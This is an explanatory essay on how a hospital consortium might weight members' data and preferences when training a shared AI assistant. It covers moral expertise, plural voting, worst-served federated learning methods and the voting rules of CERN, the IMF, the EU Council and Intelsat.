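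"Moral Experts", a short article by Peter Singer (1972), is the best-known defence of moral expertise. Singer (2024) describes it as a starting point for a lecture on how moral philosophy has changed since then. He argued that moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can spend their working lives thinking about moral questions, so it would be surprising if none of this helped them reach better-founded conclusions. He didn't claim that philosophers are infallible, and his argument applies equally to anyone else with the same training and time, which might include an experienced hospital ethics committee.

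Most philosophers seem to agree with Singer that moral expertise exists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. Philosophers have an obvious interest in being seen as moral experts, so their answers are weak evidence that they are.

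A consortium's most immediate difficulty is that there is no agreed test of moral expertise. It can measure A's accuracy on fractures because an X-ray or later surgery shows the right answer. To measure accuracy about firmness, it would already need to know the right firmness. Defenders can fairly point out that parts of moral reasoning are testable, such as whether someone notices a contradiction or forgets an affected group, and a consortium could sensibly exclude judgements that rest on clear mistakes. But two hospitals could both pass such a test while one still wants a firmness of 0.2 and the other 0.8.

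Disagreement among experts is another problem. Moral philosophers, for example, still disagree about whether consequences alone make actions right. Defenders of moral expertise fairly reply that doctors and economists also disagree, yet no one concludes that medicine and economics have no experts. But disagreement still limits how much weight the experts should get. If they split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, at most 60% of them are right, and if they split evenly, exactly half are. Some individuals may be much more accurate than the average, but the consortium has no way to identify them.

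Critics also cite a finding by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust that, on most measures, ethics professors behaved no better than other professors. This would matter if moral expertise were mainly skill at living well. It matters less if the expertise lies in judging moral questions, because people can fail to act on what they know, as a doctor who smokes may still know the dangers of smoking.

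Some philosophers accept that moral experts exist but think it is wrong to defer to them. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because an expert said so seems to be missing something, even if the expert is right. A doctor using a pooled assistant could be in this position, able to explain the medical reasons for a recommendation but not why the assistant ranks a longer life above an easier recovery. Defenders of deference reply that people who know they are biased or badly informed may do better to defer. The worry is therefore more a reason for the assistant to explain the values behind its recommendations than a reason to reject expert advice.

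In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) proposes a more modest role for moral philosophers: helping people make better-informed choices while leaving room for disagreement about how to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. That role seems right for a consortium too. Ethicists could show the hospitals what follows from a firmness of 0.8, and which patients it might harm, without getting extra votes on whether to adopt it.

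One kind of expertise about values can be tested. Shapley and Grofman suggest that, where no independently correct answer exists, the correct answer could be whatever a majority of a very large population would choose. By that definition, a hospital is an expert if it accurately predicts what patients want. The consortium can check those predictions against a survey, although it needs the predictions less once it has the survey.

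### Facts and values in one prescription

Deciding whether to prescribe warfarin for atrial fibrillation involves both facts and values. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. How many strokes it prevents and how many bleeds it causes are factual questions, but deciding how many extra bleeds are worth accepting to prevent those strokes requires a value judgment.

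Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001) put the second question to patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation and to doctors who treat the condition. On average, patients would accept up to 17.4 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years in return for warfarin's benefit, while doctors would accept up to 10.3. For aspirin, the figures were 14.7 for patients and 6.7 for doctors.

If warfarin caused 14 extra bleeds per 100 people, the average patient would take it but the average doctor wouldn't prescribe it, even if they agreed on every medical fact. If Hospital A estimates 14 extra bleeds and D estimates 9, A's better accuracy is a good reason to trust its estimate, but not to let it decide whether 14 is too many.

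A preference record doesn't separate factual estimates from values. When a doctor prefers a reply recommending warfarin to one that only lists the options, the doctor may expect fewer bleeds than colleagues do, or may fear strokes more. If developers weight that record by expertise, the weight applies to the doctor's values as well as the estimate. They could instead ask doctors to estimate the risk of bleeding, ask patients how they weigh bleeds against strokes, and apply expertise weights only to the doctors' estimates.

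Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts can be hard to separate, even in careful research. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a plan for a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, warned that doctors and patients in the earlier work may have understood the options differently. If so, some of the gap between them was a disagreement about facts. The follow-up would present the choices more carefully to find out.

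### More votes for the educated

The most famous proposal to give more political power to people with better judgement comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he wanted almost every adult to have a vote but educated people to have more than one. He argued that when two people share an interest and disagree, one of them has to give way, and it is worse if the wiser one does. He thought nobody could reliably tell which of two individuals was wiser, but that people could compare large groups with reasonable accuracy.

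Mill would have preferred to measure education by national examinations, but Britain had no such system, so he suggested using occupation. Bankers, merchants and foremen who had done their jobs successfully for about three years could have two or more votes, as could graduates and members of professions with serious entry requirements. He rejected wealth as a basis for extra votes, though he was willing to keep existing property-based ones until a better test was available. He also thought anyone, however poor, should be able to earn extra votes by taking an examination.

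Mill held that extra votes must never let the privileged group outvote everyone else. If A and B were the consortium's teaching hospitals, the log-odds weights would break this rule, because together they have 57% of the weight.

Mill also limited his argument for extra votes to matters of joint concern. If a matter concerns only one person, that person may follow their own opinion, however much wiser someone else is. How hard an assistant presses a patient to have knee surgery concerns mainly that patient. His argument therefore supports expertise weights more strongly for choices that affect everyone, such as how to ration a scarce drug, than for how firmly an assistant advises a patient.

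### Knowing better and being in charge

Some people may be better judges of what to do, but it doesn't follow that they should have more power. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's knowledge.

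Estlund instead requires a justification that every qualified point of view can accept. He doesn't fully define "qualified", but it excludes views such as the belief that one race should rule another, and includes some mistaken views. *Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003) applies this standard to Mill. Estlund grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, but denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated people within it, because those people may have other characteristics that make their judgement worse.

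Defenders of extra votes for educated people could correct for the characteristics they know about. If educated people are disproportionately rich or white, for example, defenders could give the extra votes to a representative sample of educated people. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain a disproportionate number of people with a prejudice nobody can measure or a harmful trait nobody has thought of. He thinks the history of privileged groups ruling others makes this suspicion reasonable enough to defeat the proposal.

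This objection is weaker against weights based on measured accuracy. If a hidden bias makes A's doctors misread X-rays, it lowers their score, so the weight already reflects it. The objection still applies if the test cases differ from the cases the assistant will face, and it is strongest for values, because no score would reveal a bias there. For example, specialists at A may mostly see patients whom other doctors have already judged suitable for surgery. They could then overestimate how many people want an operation, even if they never get a diagnosis wrong.

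Estlund's argument also rules out claims of special moral insight by disadvantaged groups. Hospital C might say that its doctors deserve more weight because they understand poor patients better. That claim also compares people's wisdom, and others can reasonably doubt it. Estlund says he is not defending equal votes in general.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He says that someone commits the fallacy only by treating expertise as a sufficient reason for power. He argues instead from incompetence, saying that badly informed and irrational voters shouldn't have power over others. For the hospitals, this argument might justify excluding one that did no better than chance on a factual question, but it doesn't justify giving A more than three times D's weight, since D is right 60% of the time.

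The objection is less serious for a consortium than for a country, because the five hospitals can refuse to join, while nobody chooses the government they are born under. If all five sign an agreement that gives A more weight on drug interactions, A's authority over the other hospitals comes from that agreement. The other hospitals' patients haven't signed it, so it is a poor basis for imposing A's values on them.

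### Who decides who is expert

Weighting hospitals by expertise requires someone to decide which ones are reliable. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies groups in which judges estimate each expert's competence and turn those estimates into log-odds weights. These weights are best only if the estimates are right. *Authority and Expertise* raises a related problem for political authority. If identifying the expert is as hard for people as answering the original question, following the expert doesn't help them.

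Hospitals could rate one another, as Shapley and Grofman suggest for experts with no track record. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well such ratings work, using six workshops with 123 experts in fields including medicine, ecology and animal health. The experts rated themselves and one another, then answered five to ten factual questions in their field.

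Participants agreed closely about who was most expert. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only a brief introduction. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round of answers and from −0.12 to 0.47 after discussion, where a positive figure means that people with higher status performed better. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but nine of the twelve were positive, and the groups were too small to rule out that reputation carries a little information.

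Other studies have had similar results. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their titles, employers and ages made no clear difference to their performance, though those who had published at least one paper or technical report judged their own uncertainty somewhat better. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no link between people's education, publications or experience and how accurately they predicted which research findings would hold up. Accuracy did correlate moderately with scores on a numeracy test.

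A consortium should test hospitals instead of relying on their reputations. Burgman and colleagues found that a group's average after discussion was usually more accurate than its most highly regarded member, or about as accurate. Without test results, equal weights and a good discussion are probably better than weights based on prestige.

Whoever writes the test has power over the weights, even if the test is good. Specialised hospitals do well on questions from their own field. If most of the cases came from A's speciality and A scored 95%, the log-odds formula would give A enough weight to decide every vote, including votes on subjects the test didn't cover. Prestigious hospitals have a further advantage if their senior doctors write the questions or settle the disputed answers.

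Suppose instead that the test cases were mostly long-term illnesses, which C treats every day, and that A and C swapped scores. The weighted average firmness would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, and the median from 0.6 to 0.4. The principle that the assistant should lean towards recommending one treatment would fail with 44% of the weight instead of passing with 57%, even though no hospital had changed its view.

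## Giving more weight to the institution served worst

The schemes so far calculate each hospital's weight from a fact about it, such as how many people it serves, and the consortium accepts whatever assistant results. In worst-served weighting, the consortium instead starts with the goal of making the assistant suit the least satisfied member as well as possible, then finds the weights that achieve this.

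Suppose a hospital is worse served the further the assistant's firmness is from the level the hospital prefers. The setting that brings the worst-served hospital closest to its preference is then 0.5, halfway between C's preference of 0.2 and A's of 0.8. Both are 0.3 away, and any change would leave one of them further off. This is the average when A and C each get a weight of 0.5 and the other three hospitals get zero. These weights don't depend on record counts, populations or test scores.

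### Why train for the volume-weighted mixture?

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) introduced this idea to federated learning in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. They questioned federated averaging's goal of fitting a model to everyone's data weighted by volume. For example, phones that are often charging and online contribute more training data, but their owners may be unlike most of the people who will use the model.

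A developer who doesn't know the right mixture can prepare for the least favourable one. If Lᵢ is contributor i's average loss, the developer looks for the model that minimizes

the largest value of λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_KL_K

over all weights λ that sum to one. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so this largest value is simply the loss of the worst-served contributor. An objective of this kind is called minimax.

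Mohri and colleagues adjust the model and the weights together. At each step, the algorithm changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the weighted loss. It then raises each contributor's weight in proportion to that contributor's current loss, and adjusts the weights so that they again sum to one. They prove that this procedure approaches the best result when the losses are convex. The losses of large neural networks aren't convex, but the procedure also worked in their test on a small neural network.

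This argument calls for caution when it is unclear who will use the model, so it is weaker for a consortium that knows whom its members serve. Giving more weight to the worst-served institution also protects outsiders only if their preferences resemble some mixture of the members' preferences. The sixth hospital in the earlier example preferred a firmness of 0.9, which is outside the members' range of 0.2 to 0.8.

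### Two contributors

Mohri and colleagues use a small example to show how much the two objectives can differ. In hospital terms, doctors at two hospitals compare a firm reply with a cautious one. The first hospital's doctors always choose the firm reply, and the second's split evenly. The hospitals supply equally many records, so 75% of the pooled records favour the firm reply, and the best-fitting model gives it a probability of 0.75. The losses are:

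- First hospital: −ln 0.75 = 0.288
- Second hospital: −½ ln 0.75 − ½ ln 0.25 = 0.837

Lowering the probability of the firm reply raises the first hospital's loss and reduces the second's until the probability reaches 0.5. Both losses are then −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and lowering the probability further would raise both. The minimax model therefore gives the firm reply a probability of 0.5, with all the weight on the second hospital. The first hospital's loss has risen by 0.405 to reduce the second's by 0.144.

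The second hospital's loss could never have been lower than 0.693, because no model can predict an even split any better, while the first hospital's could have been zero. If we measure each hospital by how far its loss is above its own minimum, the original model left the first hospital 0.288 above and the second only 0.144 above, so the first was worse served. Making the larger gap as small as possible would give a probability of 0.8, which leaves both hospitals 0.223 above their minimums. A consortium that promises to help its worst-served member therefore has to say how it measures service, since the measure can change which member that is.

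### What equalising costs

The same paper's tests show that helping the worst-served group can come with a small overall gain or with a larger loss for another group. In one test, a model learned to recognise shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Minimax training raised its accuracy on shirts, the hardest category, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy rose slightly too. In another test, a text predictor learned from film dialogue and formal documents. Minimax training lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 97 to 86 on documents but raised it from 62.5 to 78.5 on dialogue.

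The third test used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. It treated the 413 people with doctorates as one contributor and the 32,148 without as the other. Minimax training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5%, but lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. In groups of these sizes, that means about 8 fewer mistakes about people with doctorates and about 650 more about everyone else.

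Moving the weights away from data shares also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer records. With half the weight on A and half on C, the consortium's 20,000 records are about as informative as 6,900 equally weighted ones. With all the weight on E, they would be only as informative as 1,000. Mohri and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards data shares, and they suggest grouping similar contributors when there are many small ones. For the hospitals, the loss of precision would matter mainly on rare questions.

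### Between the average and the minimum

A consortium may want to help its worst-served member without ignoring the others. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed a way to do this from research on sharing capacity in wireless networks. Their objective, q-FFL, minimizes

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

where pᵢ is contributor i's starting weight and q sets how strongly the method favours those with high losses. A small change in Lᵢ changes its term by pᵢLᵢ^q times as much, so contributor i's effective weight is proportional to pᵢLᵢ^q. When q is 0, this is the ordinary weighted average. As q grows, the largest loss dominates and the result approaches the minimax one.

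With squared distance as the loss, the hospitals' assistant would end up at these settings:

| Starting weights | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 5 | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 0.655 | 0.577 | 0.524 | 0.5 |
| Equal | 0.46 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.5 |

The starting weights still matter at moderate values of q. The method takes weight from institutions that the assistant already suits, which aren't necessarily the large ones. With data-volume weights and q at 1, Hospital A keeps an effective weight of 0.60. C's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.29, mostly at the expense of B, whose weight falls from 0.20 to almost nothing because the assistant already suits it.

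q-FFL reduced the variance in accuracy across contributors by 45% on average compared with ordinary federated training, with little change in average accuracy. Equal client sampling, which picks every contributor equally often regardless of how much data it has, is a harder baseline to beat. The table gives accuracy on new data, in percent.

| Data | Contributors | Equal sampling: average | Equal sampling: worst tenth | q-FFL: average | q-FFL: worst tenth |
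|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 23 | 86.8 | 45.4 | 87.7 | 69.9 |
| Artificial data | 100 | 82.2 | 30.0 | 79.0 | 31.1 |
| Tweets | 1,101 | 66.6 | 21.1 | 66.5 | 23.0 |
| Shakespeare's characters | 31 | 50.9 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 42.1 |

The worst tenth gained a lot only on the vehicle sensor data. The other three improvements were one or two points, and on the artificial data the average fell by three. On the Shakespeare training data, equal sampling did better for the worst tenth, 54.1% to 48.0%. Li and colleagues suspect equal sampling overfits to contributors with very little data, so its advantage disappears on new examples.

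They also found that pushing harder for equality can lower accuracy even for those served worst. On the artificial data, raising q from 1 to 5 lowered average accuracy from 79.0% to 67.2% and accuracy for the worst tenth from 31.1% to 30.0%. In the tests against minimax training, q-FFL was more accurate even for the worst-served contributor. For people with doctorates in the census data, for example, it reached 74.4% and minimax training 73.0%. The best value of q ranged from 0.001 to 5 across the four datasets in the table, so a consortium would have to find its own by experiment.

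### Adaptive weights for preferences

These 2019 methods were for small models, mostly on tasks with correct answers. Later researchers applied the same idea to preferences. As Srewa and colleagues describe it, MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model for each group and at each step trains the language model for whichever group is doing worst. The method needs all the groups' data in one place.

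The two federated studies by Srewa and colleagues, from December 2025 and April 2026, avoid this because each group scores the model's answers locally. Both studies compare an adaptive rule with the plain average and the minimum.

The adaptive rule in the April study, *APPA*, first updates each group's history, hᵢ:

new hᵢ = 0.8 × old hᵢ + 0.2 × group i's average score in this round

It then turns the histories into weights that sum to one:

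αᵢ = e^((1 − hᵢ)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − hⱼ)/0.1)

A group whose history is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. Finally, the server combines the groups' scores for an answer, rᵢ, into one reward:

R = ln[(e^(α₁r₁) + e^(α₂r₂) + … + e^(α_Nr_N)) / N]

This looks more complicated than it is. When x is small, eˣ is close to 1 + x and ln(1 + x) is close to x, so if the weights are small,

R ≈ (α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α_Nr_N) / N

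This is an adaptive weighted average, divided by the number of groups. The division hardly matters, because Srewa and colleagues rescale the rewards before each update. When a few groups have large weights, the exact formula slightly favours groups that already like the answer. Only the weights help badly served groups.

Suppose the five hospitals score answers as 1 minus the distance, as before, and training follows the weighted average. The assistant settles at about 0.49, where the weights on either side balance. At that point the weights are 0.44 for A, 0.33 for C, 0.12 for D, 0.06 for B and 0.05 for E.

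When the groups' scores are similar enough, the server stops applying the rule and returns to the plain average. It measures similarity with a fairness index, 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. The December study switched to the plain average at an index of 0.9, which is very lenient. If the hospitals' assistant were set at 0.8, exactly as A wants, A would score it 1.0 and C would score it 0.4, but the index would be 0.904, high enough for the server to use the plain average.

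### What the preference experiments found

In the December study, Srewa and colleagues treated countries in the Pew surveys as contributors and trained Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. On two of the measures they used as rewards, the fairness index was already 0.97 or higher before this stage of training, so the adaptive rule was probably just the plain average in those tests. The adaptive rule and the plain average had the same scores on most measures.

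Another test asked the model to rank the possible answers to a question as people in each country would. With the recommended reward, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for the plain average. According to the paper's discussion, the adaptive rule also had the best score for the worst-served country, but the paper's table shows the plain average ahead, 0.47 to 0.45.

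The April study raised the threshold to 0.99, so the adaptive weights stayed on longer. It tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on the same surveys and on a US survey divided into demographic groups. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each answer in the first task, and rank the answers in the second. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell below gives the average over countries, then the score for the worst-served country.

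| Model and task | Plain average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama 3B, shares | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen 0.6B, shares | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Gemma 2B, ranking | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama 3B, ranking | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
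| Qwen 0.6B, ranking | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

The abstract reports that the adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. That figure comes from Gemma's ranking test, where the score was 0.359 with plain averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule. Before any of this training, Gemma scored 0.434 for its worst-served country, so most of the 28% gap exists because plain averaging lowered the score. The adaptive rule improved on the original model by only about 6%.

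Typical gains were smaller. On the US survey, the worst-served group gained about 2% when Gemma and Llama predicted shares, and between 2% and 10% in the ranking tests. The median gain across models, tasks and surveys was about 6%, excluding one test in which the minimum rule won.

The exception came when Qwen, the smallest model, predicted shares on the US survey. The minimum rule's average score there was 0.823, and the adaptive rule's was 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. The minimum rule also did slightly better for the worst-served group in two of the US ranking tests.

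The adaptive rule beat the plain average in every row of the table, even on the average score, which the plain average is supposed to maximise. This couldn't have happened if training had found the best model for each rule. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from how well training went rather than from a fairer balance between countries. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain if the experiment were repeated.

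There is also less conflict in the surveys than among the hospitals. After its initial fine-tuning, Gemma scored 0.786 on average and 0.779 for its worst-served country, so no country was served much worse than average. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. Every question was multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would word advice to a patient.

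The scores also compare the model's answers with each country's predicted opinions, because many countries answered only some of the questions. The predictor was trained with more weight on countries that supplied more data. If it misjudges a country that supplied little data, the adaptive rule will give extra weight to opinions that country's people don't hold.

### Four reasons for a low score

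A low score shows that the model fits a contributor's reported judgements badly, but not why. The contributor might be neglected, noisy, extreme or insincere, and only neglect is a clear reason to give it more weight.

The vehicle sensors are the best example of neglect. Compared with ordinary federated training, q-FFL raised accuracy for the worst tenth of sensors from 43.0% to 69.9%, while the best tenth fell only from 95.7% to 94.0%. The model could serve the neglected sensors much better with little loss of accuracy for the others. Something similar could happen if one hospital's patients often asked about a condition that the assistant had rarely encountered.

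A noisy contributor gains much less from extra weight. In the example with two hospitals, the evenly split doctors reached their lowest possible loss only when the other hospital's result was no better than a coin flip. Doctors who split evenly after careful thought would also produce the same records as doctors who click at random, and both groups would get the same weight.

Giving more weight to the institution served worst helps an extreme contributor but makes the result worse for others. Moving the assistant from 0.46 to 0.5 brings it 0.04 closer to A and B and takes it 0.04 further from C, D and E. Whether that is fair depends on how much each hospital's patients have at stake.

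Developers could partly distinguish these cases by temporarily giving a low-scoring hospital more weight. If its score rises and the other hospitals' scores barely fall, it had too little weight before. If its score hardly changes, its records may be noisy. If it gains about as much as the others lose, it disagrees with them.

### Feigned dissatisfaction

A hospital that gains weight when it is dissatisfied has a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction. Suppose A subtracts 0.2 from every score it reports. Under fixed weights this would have no effect, because it lowers every answer's total equally. Under the adaptive rule, A's history falls by 0.2 and its weight rises, so the assistant settles at 0.58 instead of 0.49.

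A hospital might do this without dishonesty if its doctors were hard to please. If C also subtracted 0.2, the assistant would return to about 0.5, but the more moderate hospitals would have lost most of their remaining influence.

The pure minimax rule also rewards hospitals for exaggerating their preferences. If A reports 1 instead of 0.8, the midpoint moves from 0.5 to 0.6, more than twice as far as an equally weighted average would. C can respond by reporting 0, which brings the midpoint back to 0.5. Once both have done this, the assistant stays at 0.5 whatever the hospitals really want, as long as at least one wants more than 0.5 and another wants less.

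The method in *APPA* offers some protection against a hospital pretending to be served badly, because a shared formula calculates its score by comparing the model's answer with the hospital's predicted preferences. But the hospital keeps the examples behind the prediction and runs the calculation itself, so the server can't check either. This privacy is what makes federated training attractive, but it also makes pretending hard to detect. An independent survey of patients would be a better check, and a cap on each weight would reduce the reward for pretending.

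### The worst-off people

John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defence of helping the worst off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. By analogy, hospitals that didn't know which of the five they would be might agree to protect the one the assistant served worst.

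The analogy with Rawls fails because the worst-served institution needn't contain the worst-off people. Rawls was concerned with people's shares of things like income, wealth and opportunity, and the gap between the assistant's firmness and a hospital's preferred firmness measures none of these. With population weights, the assistant's firmness is 0.416, and hospital A is furthest from its preference. Minimax weighting would raise the firmness to 0.5 to benefit A, even if C's patients were poorer and sicker. In the census experiment, the worst-served contributor was the group of people with doctorates.

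An institution's average can also hide people whom the model serves badly. If a tenth of Hospital E's patients needed much more cautious advice than the rest, E could still report a high score. A consortium that followed Rawls would have to identify the least advantaged patients across all five hospitals and find out which assistant helped them most.

*FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) aims for fairness between demographic groups instead of institutions. Each institution corrects for bias in its own training data and reports how differently the shared model treats two groups, such as men and women. The server then lowers the weight of institutions whose gap is unusually far from the gap across all institutions, and raises the weight of those whose gap is close to it.

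One test of the method used income predictions for the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, each treated as an institution. The gap between white and non-white people in how often the model correctly identified high earners shrank from 6.2 percentage points to 5.0, and accuracy barely changed. In another test, the model predicted stress among nurses at a Los Angeles hospital, with day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants treated as the three institutions. The gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identified high stress fell from 19.9 points to 0.4. But overall accuracy was only 55.6%, and a model that guessed at random would also have had no gap.

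The new measure of success is the useful part for a consortium. The consortium could compare patients by illness, language or income across all the hospitals, and judge the assistant by how well it served the worst-off group. This would require patient information that hospitals may be reluctant to share, though *FairFed* uses encrypted totals to keep each institution's figures hidden from the server.

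### What outliers gain

Under the pure minimax rule, unlike equal votes, an institution can't gain influence by registering as several members. If Hospital A registers its five campuses separately, the midpoint between the extremes stays at 0.5. Copying records doesn't increase its influence either. The softer versions lose some of this protection. Under the adaptive rule, each campus would get its own weight, and the assistant would move from 0.49 to 0.56.

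But extra copies have no effect under the minimax rule only because it ignores how many institutions hold each preference and how many patients they serve. If ten more hospitals joined and all wanted a firmness of 0.4, the assistant would stay at 0.5. If instead one clinic with only 600 patients joined and wanted 0, the assistant would move to 0.4. Hospital E, whose preference is closest to the equally weighted average of the five, has no influence under the minimax rule and a weight of only 0.05 under the adaptive one. The influence goes to A and C, the two hospitals whose preferences are furthest from everyone else's.

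## How existing consortia divide control

Countries have run laboratories, funds and satellites together for decades. The four bodies compared here divide votes among their members equally or by money, population or use. None gives extra votes to its least satisfied member, but they let unhappy members block decisions.

### Equal votes and unequal bills

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives every member state one vote on its governing council. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's financial contribution on its average national income over three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has the same vote as the smallest member.

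Equal votes favour small states, but the convention protects the large payers in other ways. Two-thirds of all members must agree to the scale of contributions. The council can also cap any one state's share of a programme's cost, and any state in that programme can then veto a change to the cap. States pay only for the programmes they join. Large new programmes need the support of two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of the members taking part. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

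These protections probably make equal votes easier for rich states to accept. It probably also helps that CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available, so a state that loses a vote about an experiment still gets the findings. With a shared AI model, a hospital that loses a vote about how firm the assistant should be gets an assistant it didn't want.

A consortium could still separate payment from votes, for example by counting Hospital A's records towards its share of the costs.

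### Votes that follow money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, ties votes to payment. Each member has a quota, a permanent financial contribution that depends mainly on the size of its economy. The quota determines both the member's voting power and how much it can borrow, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

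The IMF uses this formula as a guide to what each quota should be:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term in the quota formula is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures its payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly favours small economies, just as exponents below one favour small languages in multilingual training. Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ a lot from the formula's results.

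Each of the IMF's 191 members also receives the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502% of all votes, or about 0.029% per member. A country with 0.001% of the quotas therefore has about 0.03% of the votes, roughly thirty times its quota share. The United States has 17.43% of the quotas and about 16.5% of the votes.

The IMF can approve loans by a simple majority, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* notes that the United States, with 16.5% of the votes, can block any decision that needs 85%.

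A veto helps a member prevent change but not bring it about. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports Dennis Leech's finding that US voting power is much greater than the US share of the votes but declines steeply as the required majority rises. Leech also found that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. The hospitals show why a large member loses power as the threshold rises. Under population weights, C has a 75% chance of deciding a simple majority vote. If a decision needs 85%, A and B can block it too, so the chance that C's vote decides the outcome falls to 19%, the same as theirs.

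The IMF's first quotas were negotiated, and the formula was meant to justify them. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who wrote the original formula in 1943, later recalled being told that it had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China less still.

Quotas have also been slow to follow changes in the world economy. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites a 2003 study by Rapkin and Strand, who found that Japan, South Korea and China were significantly under-represented for the size of their economies, trade and reserves. One country's share can rise only if another's falls. The shares were last revised in 2010, and the change took effect in 2016. Any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can veto a reduction in its own share.

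### Counting members and people together

The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, combines equal votes with population weights. Since 2014, most laws have needed the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. As a result, neither the small states nor a few large ones can pass a law alone.

States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Without this condition, Germany, France and Italy could block any law by themselves, since they have about 47% of the population.

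Governments took more than a decade to settle on this rule and put it into effect. The Nice Treaty had given Spain and Poland 27 votes each and Germany 29, although Germany had about twice as many people as either. In 2003 Spain and Poland rejected a draft that required half the states and 60% of the population, because they would have lost influence. The following year governments raised the thresholds to 55% and 65%. Poland reopened the question in 2007 and asked for square-root weights. Governments instead agreed to delay the new rule until 2014 and to let any state ask for a vote under the old rules until 2017.

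### Limiting the largest member

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites, had one member, the United States, that was far larger than the rest. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat based each member's votes on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the US share because of calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

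The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it if those three supported it.

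In the Intelsat negotiations, the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The United States also had reason to compromise, because it wanted a quick success in the space race and needed ground stations in other countries. Intelsat's history is therefore better evidence of what unequal partners will agree to than of what is fair.

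The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), each member's investment still depended on its use of the system, with a minimum for all members. Votes on the board depended on investment, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The agreement divided any excess equally among the other governors.

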